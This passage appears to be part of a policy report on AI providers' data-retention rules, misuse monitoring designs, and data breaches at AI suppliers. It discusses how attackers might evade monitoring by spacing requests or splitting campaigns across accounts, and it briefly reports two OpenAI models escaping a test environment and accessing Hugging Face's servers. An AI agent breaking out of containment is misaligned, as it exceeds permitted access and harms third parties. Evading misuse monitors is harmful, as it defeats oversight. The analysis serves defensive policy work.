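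The rule also does not cover the models used in most of the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that, apart from one distillation campaign, the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of these is a Covered Model, so an approved customer can still use them with zero retention. It is a little unfair to judge the rule by these cases, because they go back to December 2025 and Fable 5 came out only in June. Anthropic can also argue that stronger models make each undetected attack worse.

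### What customers objected to

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the 30-day rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

Regulated firms mostly accepted the security argument, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, but many found it hard to use a model whose provider stored their data. Strict rules govern who may see a law firm's privileged papers, a bank's unpublished financial information or a drug company's safety reports. These firms have staff with the training and clearance to read such material, which Anthropic's reviewers lack even if the company keeps their number small and logs their work carefully.

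The rule also caused difficulties with contracts. A company that lets a new supplier store its customers' data may have to notify all of them, rewrite agreements and check the supplier's storage against its own rules. A software firm that had promised its clients that no AI provider would keep their data could not use Fable 5 on their work without breaking or renegotiating that promise. Anthropic's setting made the change look smaller than it was, because one administrator could use a dialog box to accept the data retention that the firm's lawyers had negotiated to avoid.

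Amazon told customers of its Bedrock service in June that their Claude data would leave Amazon's "data and security boundary" once they turned storage on, according to the announcement quoted in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, a Hacker News discussion. Anthropic's current help article says that data stored through Bedrock stays with Amazon. Customers who decided in June may have turned the model down over terms that no longer apply.

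The period was also open-ended. In a second discussion on the forum, lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one user pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The user added that a programming agent may send a company's entire code to the model, all of which could then be stored. Anthropic's exceptions for investigations and legal duties are common, but a customer cannot know when they apply to its own data.

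Help Net Security reports that regulated companies could not use the models under the June rule, and The Stack writes of enterprise customers who were "put off". Neither outlet reports how many firms were affected. Anthropic did not extend the rule to its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, so these firms could still use a strong Claude model.

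### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI presented its alternative on 19 August 2026. It kept zero data retention for eligible API customers using its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting its staff read them. Consumer accounts are not eligible. OpenAI described the process in four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the existing classifiers check it on its own.
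2. The text goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
3. Automated systems read related requests together and look for signs of misuse, or of an AI agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal that gives its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert.

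OpenAI then uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. To appeal, the customer can look up the chats in its own records and send OpenAI the relevant text. In its announcement, OpenAI did not define the possible actions or state whether a customer under investigation could lose zero data retention.

Under the second step, zero data retention now has a narrower meaning. The provider retains nothing it can read, but the text is still kept, in OpenAI's words, "on infrastructure the customer controls". The automated systems have to read the text unencrypted at some point, wherever it is stored, so the customer has to trust that OpenAI's software deletes what it reads and sends back only the signal.

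Technology can replace part of that trust. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses how in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a conference talk. Confidential computing, which RAND lists among its defences for model weights, would let only verified software read the chats. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software the machine is running. A bank could then release its data only to the program its own experts had inspected. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the remaining problems. A provider has to update its misuse detector often as attackers change their methods, and the bank would have to inspect each new version or go back to trusting the provider.

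In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers, and it planned to begin a wider rollout in September and publish a technical paper. Technical details were not public at the time of the preview, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that by November the company was also running early tests of private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them.

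### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own design on 1 September, 12 weeks after the June rule took effect. It had developed the design with more than 100 customers, including members of a security group for the largest American banks. Competition may have sped up the announcement, but Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was already working on the system.

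Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still requires customers to keep prompts and answers from Covered Models for 30 days, but lets them store this data in their own cloud accounts. If a bank has turned on all the options and one of its analysts asks Fable 5.2 to review some code, Claude answers and the usual classifiers check the exchange. The text then moves to the bank's storage, under the bank's encryption keys and access rules, and the provider promptly deletes its temporary copies, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

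From time to time, Anthropic's software scans the data the bank has stored. Jon Turow, who heads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the cloud service runs these scans and that each lasts 15 minutes. The scans check for attempts to develop biological weapons or hacking tools, and for signs that someone is using stolen logins.

If the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case, a record that lists the type of harm, the case's status and the reference numbers of the suspicious chats, but none of their text. The bank's security team can fetch the record from storage or have it sent to the system that collects its other security alerts. The team reads the chats, decides what happened and reports to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the chats.

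Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a firm that turns on only customer storage could still allow Anthropic's staff to review flagged chats. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and for moving data in and out. Turow expects this cost to be "immaterial" compared with their other cloud bills.

Anthropic opened a public beta for eligible customers on 23 November 2026, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tested it privately. Customers can use it directly or through Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, where the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its systems. Anthropic says Microsoft's service will follow. The June rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise plans, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer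 Pushback*.

Until a customer can move to the new system, Anthropic may let it use the Fable models with true zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this temporary option, for example in response to misuse. The option is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in August that 30-day storage was "essential" to detect sophisticated attacks. Anthropic probably judged that established companies it had approved were unlikely to launch such attacks themselves. However, attackers can also steal logins from established companies, and Anthropic had given stolen logins as one reason for the rule.

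### Where the designs differ

The table compares the June rule with the two later systems, assuming that a customer of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has turned on all the options.

| | June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company for Amazon Bedrock and Google | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer |
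| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff learn | The text of flagged chats | The category and severity of an alert | An alert and data about it, but no text |
| Who investigates | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer, which may share text with OpenAI | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
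| Who can cut off access | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic moved to roughly OpenAI's position. Its argument for the June rule had supported storing the text but did not show that the provider had to store it.

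Moving the investigation to the customer can prevent mistaken bans. A bank's security team can find out in one phone call that the person asking about software flaws is its own tester, while a reviewer at Anthropic might ban him. But the move also gives the bank more work. Gogia says that zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation rather than removing it, and Help Net Security adds that the customer must now staff the alert queue.

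This arrangement works badly if the customer is the attacker. A front company that received a Safety Case would learn which of its chats were flagged and could report that they were harmless. Anthropic would have its own alert, but no text to check the report against. Eligibility rules help, since a front company would first have to pass as a respectable business. A dishonest employee on the security team that receives the alerts could exploit the same weakness.

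Linking accounts may also be harder when each customer's data is stored separately. In the invented example, the man could open one account through Amazon and another through Google. If each cloud company scans only the data it holds, neither will see the whole plan. Anthropic gave misuse across accounts as a reason for storing data, but did not say in its announcement whether its software can compare chats stored by different customers. Anthropic could perhaps match the alerts, but there would be none if each half of the plan looked harmless.

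The provider can cut off the customer under all three arrangements. Under the newer two, it may have to decide without seeing what the customer wrote. A hospital that depends on Claude could lose access over a misread exchange about toxins. The hospital could share the text to get its service back, but that might mean disclosing patients' records. A fairer procedure would give the customer a fixed time to investigate before the provider acted, unless there were signs of immediate danger in the alert.

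Customers that store the text themselves also take on the legal and security risks of holding it. A firm that used to keep no record of its lawyers' prompts now has 30 days of them, which a court can order it to preserve or hand over. The stored text may also include the firm's most sensitive code and documents, which makes it a good target for thieves, although the firm can protect it as well as it protects its other files.

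### The contractors' transcripts

The best-documented benefit of keeping chats comes from a failure at Anthropic. Contractors from outside vendors chat with Claude and rate its answers, and Anthropic uses their feedback in training. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not block anything on the platforms these contractors used. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

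The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. Chats that a classifier would have flagged therefore left no record, and reviewers never learned of them. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated person seeking a weapon. It added that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors as a red-teamer, someone who tries to make the model misbehave.

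Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message the contractors had sent during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 of the others came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either good or bad ends, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short.

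Without the transcripts, Anthropic could only have guessed. The review also led the company to say that its February report should have rated the risk from its models as "low" rather than "very low". That report had not considered the contractors' platforms. Anthropic now thinks it is more likely that there are other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about.

But the review could not rule out misuse. Sonnet 5 may have missed dangerous conversations, and the number it flagged doesn't indicate how many it missed. It searched the contractors' messages, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. Transcripts also can't show what someone later did with an answer.

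The review was least thorough for red-teaming, where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic had named red-teaming as the job a malicious person would have taken, and honest and malicious red-teamers type much the same things. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. Even if the sample had included one, the reader might not have recognized it. Reading all 378 would have taken a few people a few days.

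The case doesn't justify a 30-day rule either, because if traffic was steady, 30 days of storage would have left about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges to review. The case supports keeping records for a year or more, at least where the writers are paid contractors who know the company will use what they write. A business customer's chats are different because they contain secrets that the provider has no other reason to hold.

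If the same faulty setting had affected business customers' chats under the old zero data retention, Anthropic would have had no saved chats to recheck. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it could in principle run its repaired software on the last 30 days of chats in each customer's storage. That would be enough after a recent fault, but not after one that had gone unnoticed for most of a year.

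### What neither company has published

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often its monitoring detects a real attack. The January edition of Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025 but gives no detection rate (Anthropic, 2026). A rise in bans could mean better detection, more attackers or more mistakes.

False alarms matter most to the customers who now have to investigate them. Suppose a bank's staff and agents run 200,000 sessions a month, and each alert takes two hours to check. If the software wrongly flags one session in 10,000, the bank has 20 false alarms and 40 hours of work a month. At one in 1,000, it has 200 false alarms and 400 hours, enough work for two or three full-time analysts. The bank cannot plan for this without knowing the false-alarm rate, and tired analysts may start to close cases without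 reading them. OpenAI gave few details of how its system handles false alarms, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*.

Anthropic also hasn't disclosed how far back its scans go, as Help Net Security points out. The company may have a good reason, since an attacker who knew the figure could space out requests to stay outside that range. But customers must store the text for 30 days, and if the scans went back only a week, the other 23 days would add risk without helping to catch anyone.

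Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Gogia thinks the hard part of OpenAI's design is verification, not feasibility. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but had not done so by August.

Both companies could hire independent testers to run simulated attack campaigns through customer accounts. The testers would split each campaign across different numbers of accounts, spread it over anywhere from a day to several months, and mix in innocent traffic. Each campaign would run against three versions of the monitoring: one that checked single requests, one that kept only scores and counts, and one that could search 30 days of text. The difference between the second and third would show what the stored text adds, and so whether customers need to keep it. The companies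 could publish the overall detection and false-alarm rates but give the results for each campaign length only to auditors and regulators, so that attackers could not use them to choose a pace that avoids detection.

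## Data exposed at suppliers and in open databases

AI developers share parts of their corpora, logs and models with other companies. Labelling firms hire people to write and grade training examples, hosting companies store files, analytics firms measure how customers use a website, and evaluators test models for dangerous behaviour. Between January 2025 and July 2026, intruders or careless staff exposed data at several of these suppliers. One developer, DeepSeek, exposed its own users' chats.

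### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek was becoming famous for its R1 model, the cloud-security firm Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's systems anyone on the internet could reach. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that required no password. Wiz reports that the database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. Anyone with a web browser could run any query and had full control of the database, so they could have altered records as well as read them.

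The researchers only listed what the database contained. They thought an intruder might also have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on its settings, but did not test this. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported the exposure.

The log's oldest entries dated from 6 January, less than four weeks before Fortune (2025) covered the discovery on 31 January. These dates do not show how long the database had been open or whether anyone had found it before Wiz.

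Each entry recorded which internal service had produced it, so this was probably a log engineers used to find faults, not the store behind users' chat histories. Developers easily overlook the copies of chats in such logs. A company can delete a chat from its main storage on time and still have the text in a log, so its deletion rules need to cover both.

### Mixpanel's copy of OpenAI's customer details

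OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to measure how people used its API website. An attacker got into Mixpanel's systems through a fraudulent text message, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025). Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November 2025, but by then the attacker had exported a dataset.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the attacker may have obtained: names, email addresses, rough locations, account numbers, and browser and operating system details. The attacker got no chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details, presumably because OpenAI had never sent them to Mixpanel.

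Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days after noticing the attack. OpenAI announced the breach the next day, stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for all suppliers. In December it clarified that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API site. It had already notified them.

A thief who knows someone's name, email address and OpenAI account number can write a convincing fake message from OpenAI. Mixpanel could have counted visits without names or email addresses if OpenAI had sent it a random number for each account and kept the list matching those numbers to people.

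### Mercor and its rival customers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all customers, so a breach at Mercor might expose information about four competing developers.

The attack on Mercor began when a group called TeamPCP compromised a security scanner and used it to steal the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI models. In late March 2026 the group published two altered versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed them. The versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor told Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was "one of thousands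 of companies" affected. The thieves could have had access to Mercor for longer than 40 minutes, because stolen passwords work until someone changes them.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, and a lawsuit alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. According to The Next Web, the alleged haul included source code, a user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Mercor (2026) said in June that its investigation had found that the breach affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The lawsuit's figure could be consistent with Mercor's statement, since 40,000 is about 0.8% of five million. Mercor started notifying the affected experts on 25 June, about three months after the theft.

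By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the exposed data included facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor calls the claims speculative. If thieves got the screenshots, they may have seen customers' confidential tasks as well as the contractors' private information.

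The customers mainly worried that thieves had learned how the customers choose training data and what instructions they give labellers. Nobody has publicly confirmed this. Mercor says the effect on customers was very limited because many of them have its experts work on the customers' own platforms.

Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic made no public comment at first. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor does not count Meta as one. Although Mercor lost a large customer over the breach, the incident apparently did little to deter investors. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn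 valuation and buys Deeptune* that in July the company was discussing new investment at a $20 billion valuation, twice its value the previous October.

### An API key at Anthropic's labelling vendors

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were misusing its models. The company found that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time.

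According to The Next Web, the contractors had this access for several weeks and could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. The faulty setting had disabled the safety filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, so nothing blocked requests about biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. It says the contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or its core networks. That month, Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Mythos Preview had been accessed without authorisation through a vendor's systems, probably in the same incident.

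Anthropic reviewed the logs and rated the risk as low. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, but worries far more that they might have collected its answers for distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack if they bring a real improvement in high-risk skills. A program running continuously could collect that many in two weeks at about 30 an hour. There is no public evidence that the contractors collected answers for this purpose.

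An expiry date on the key would have helped only a little, because the contractors could have exploited the flaw again to get a new key. Restricting the key to the models and tasks they were assigned, and limiting its daily requests, would have been a stronger protection.

### Hosts and evaluators

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and accessed its servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. An intruder at such a host may read customers' private files, copy the access tokens their software uses, or alter public files that thousands of people will download.

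After such a breach, customers should replace their tokens and assume that someone may have read any private file the intruder could reach. To check for tampering, they can compare each file's digital fingerprint with a record kept outside the host, since an intruder could have changed a fingerprint stored only there along with the file. Without this check, developers could unknowingly train on a corpus the intruder had poisoned.

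The host also needs tools for its own investigation. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on Claude models wrongly flagged its analysis of the attack as an attempt to carry one out.

Evaluators are a different kind of supplier. They may receive a model before its public release, sometimes with its safeguards off. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three developers involved one testing company. Like Mercor, that company was a single supplier whose mistakes could affect several competitors.

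According to the law firm Lowenstein, OpenAI took about a week after the agent's reported escape to realise that its own testing was responsible, and by then the victim had contacted the FBI. Anthropic, by comparison, told the affected organisations within days of starting its review of saved transcripts.

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, so the review in late July would have missed it if test transcripts had been kept for only 30 days. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three.

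### What contracts and engineering can do

The GDPR requires a company's contract with a supplier that processes personal data on its behalf to cover deletion or return of the data and to let the company audit the supplier. The supplier also needs the company's permission to bring in subcontractors. Article 33 requires the supplier to report a breach to the company "without undue delay", but does not set a number of hours. Regulators generally start the company's 72-hour deadline when the company learns of the breach, so a late report from the supplier delays every notice that follows. The contract can limit this delay by requiring, say, a first notice within 24 hours and the affected records within five days.

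These rules protect labelling instructions and access to an unreleased model only when personal data is involved. Otherwise, the developer has to negotiate protection itself. The table lists proposed terms and limits for each kind of supplier.

| Supplier | What it may hold | Technical limits | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Chat samples, instructions, access to models | Work on the developer's platform; keys that expire and open only assigned models | Staff vetting; deletion after each project; separate teams for rival customers |
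| Cloud or file host | Corpora, weights, logs | Encryption keys held by the customer; fingerprints stored elsewhere | Notice within 24 hours; help with investigations |
| Analytics firm | Records of website use | Random numbers instead of names; automatic deletion after a few months | No other uses; prompt handover of affected records |
| Evaluator | Early access to models, test transcripts | Isolated networks; accounts that close when the test ends | Transcripts kept for a year; immediate notice to the developer and any victim |
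| Free software library | Nothing itself, but it can read what the machine holds | Fixed versions; a delay before updates; few passwords on each machine | Usually none |

Audit rights would probably not have prevented the theft at Mercor, because an auditor who visited in February would have found an ordinary copy of LiteLLM. A rule that staff wait three days before installing a new version would have prevented it, because the altered versions were gone within the hour. The rule needs an exception for urgent fixes, since it would otherwise leave known flaws unrepaired for three days.

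The protection a contract gives also depends on the supplier's ability to carry it out. In November 2026 the labelling firm Sama, a former contractor to Meta and OpenAI, was liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). A supplier is unlikely to keep its promise to delete a customer's files once the staff who would do it have left. If labellers work on the developer's own platform, the developer can close their accounts and has much less data to recover.

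### Whether the least protected copy decides

If any copy of a file will do, a thief's chance of stealing it is at least as high as the chance of stealing the least protected copy, and the overall risk can be much higher. People who work in security often say that data is only as safe as its least protected copy, but that copy sets only the minimum risk.

Suppose that a developer's own server has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, and that five suppliers hold the same file with a 5% chance each. If the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

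1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 23.4%

Perfectly securing the developer's own server would lower this only to 22.6%, while removing one supplier's copy would lower it to 19.4%. A developer in this position should focus less on securing its main server and more on reducing the number of copies.

DeepSeek's exposed database most clearly supports the claim that data is only as secure as its least protected copy, because the chats were readable there however well the company guarded its main systems. The Mercor breach also supports the claim, at least for contractors' personal data. The evidence is weaker for the developers' training methods because nobody has shown what the thieves learned.

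The Mixpanel breach exposed names and contact details but not OpenAI's chats, because Mixpanel had no copy of them. The incident at Anthropic's vendors did not expose any weights, because the contractors could only send requests to the models. However, it showed that someone can misuse a model without getting past the defences that RAND's security levels measure. To assess the risk of such misuse, a developer has to count the ways to reach a model as well as the copies of its weights.

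The claim does not hold for tampering. An attacker who wants to poison other people's models gains little by altering a neglected copy that nobody uses. The best target is the most widely downloaded copy, such as a popular dataset on Hugging Face or a library like LiteLLM, even if it is also the best guarded.
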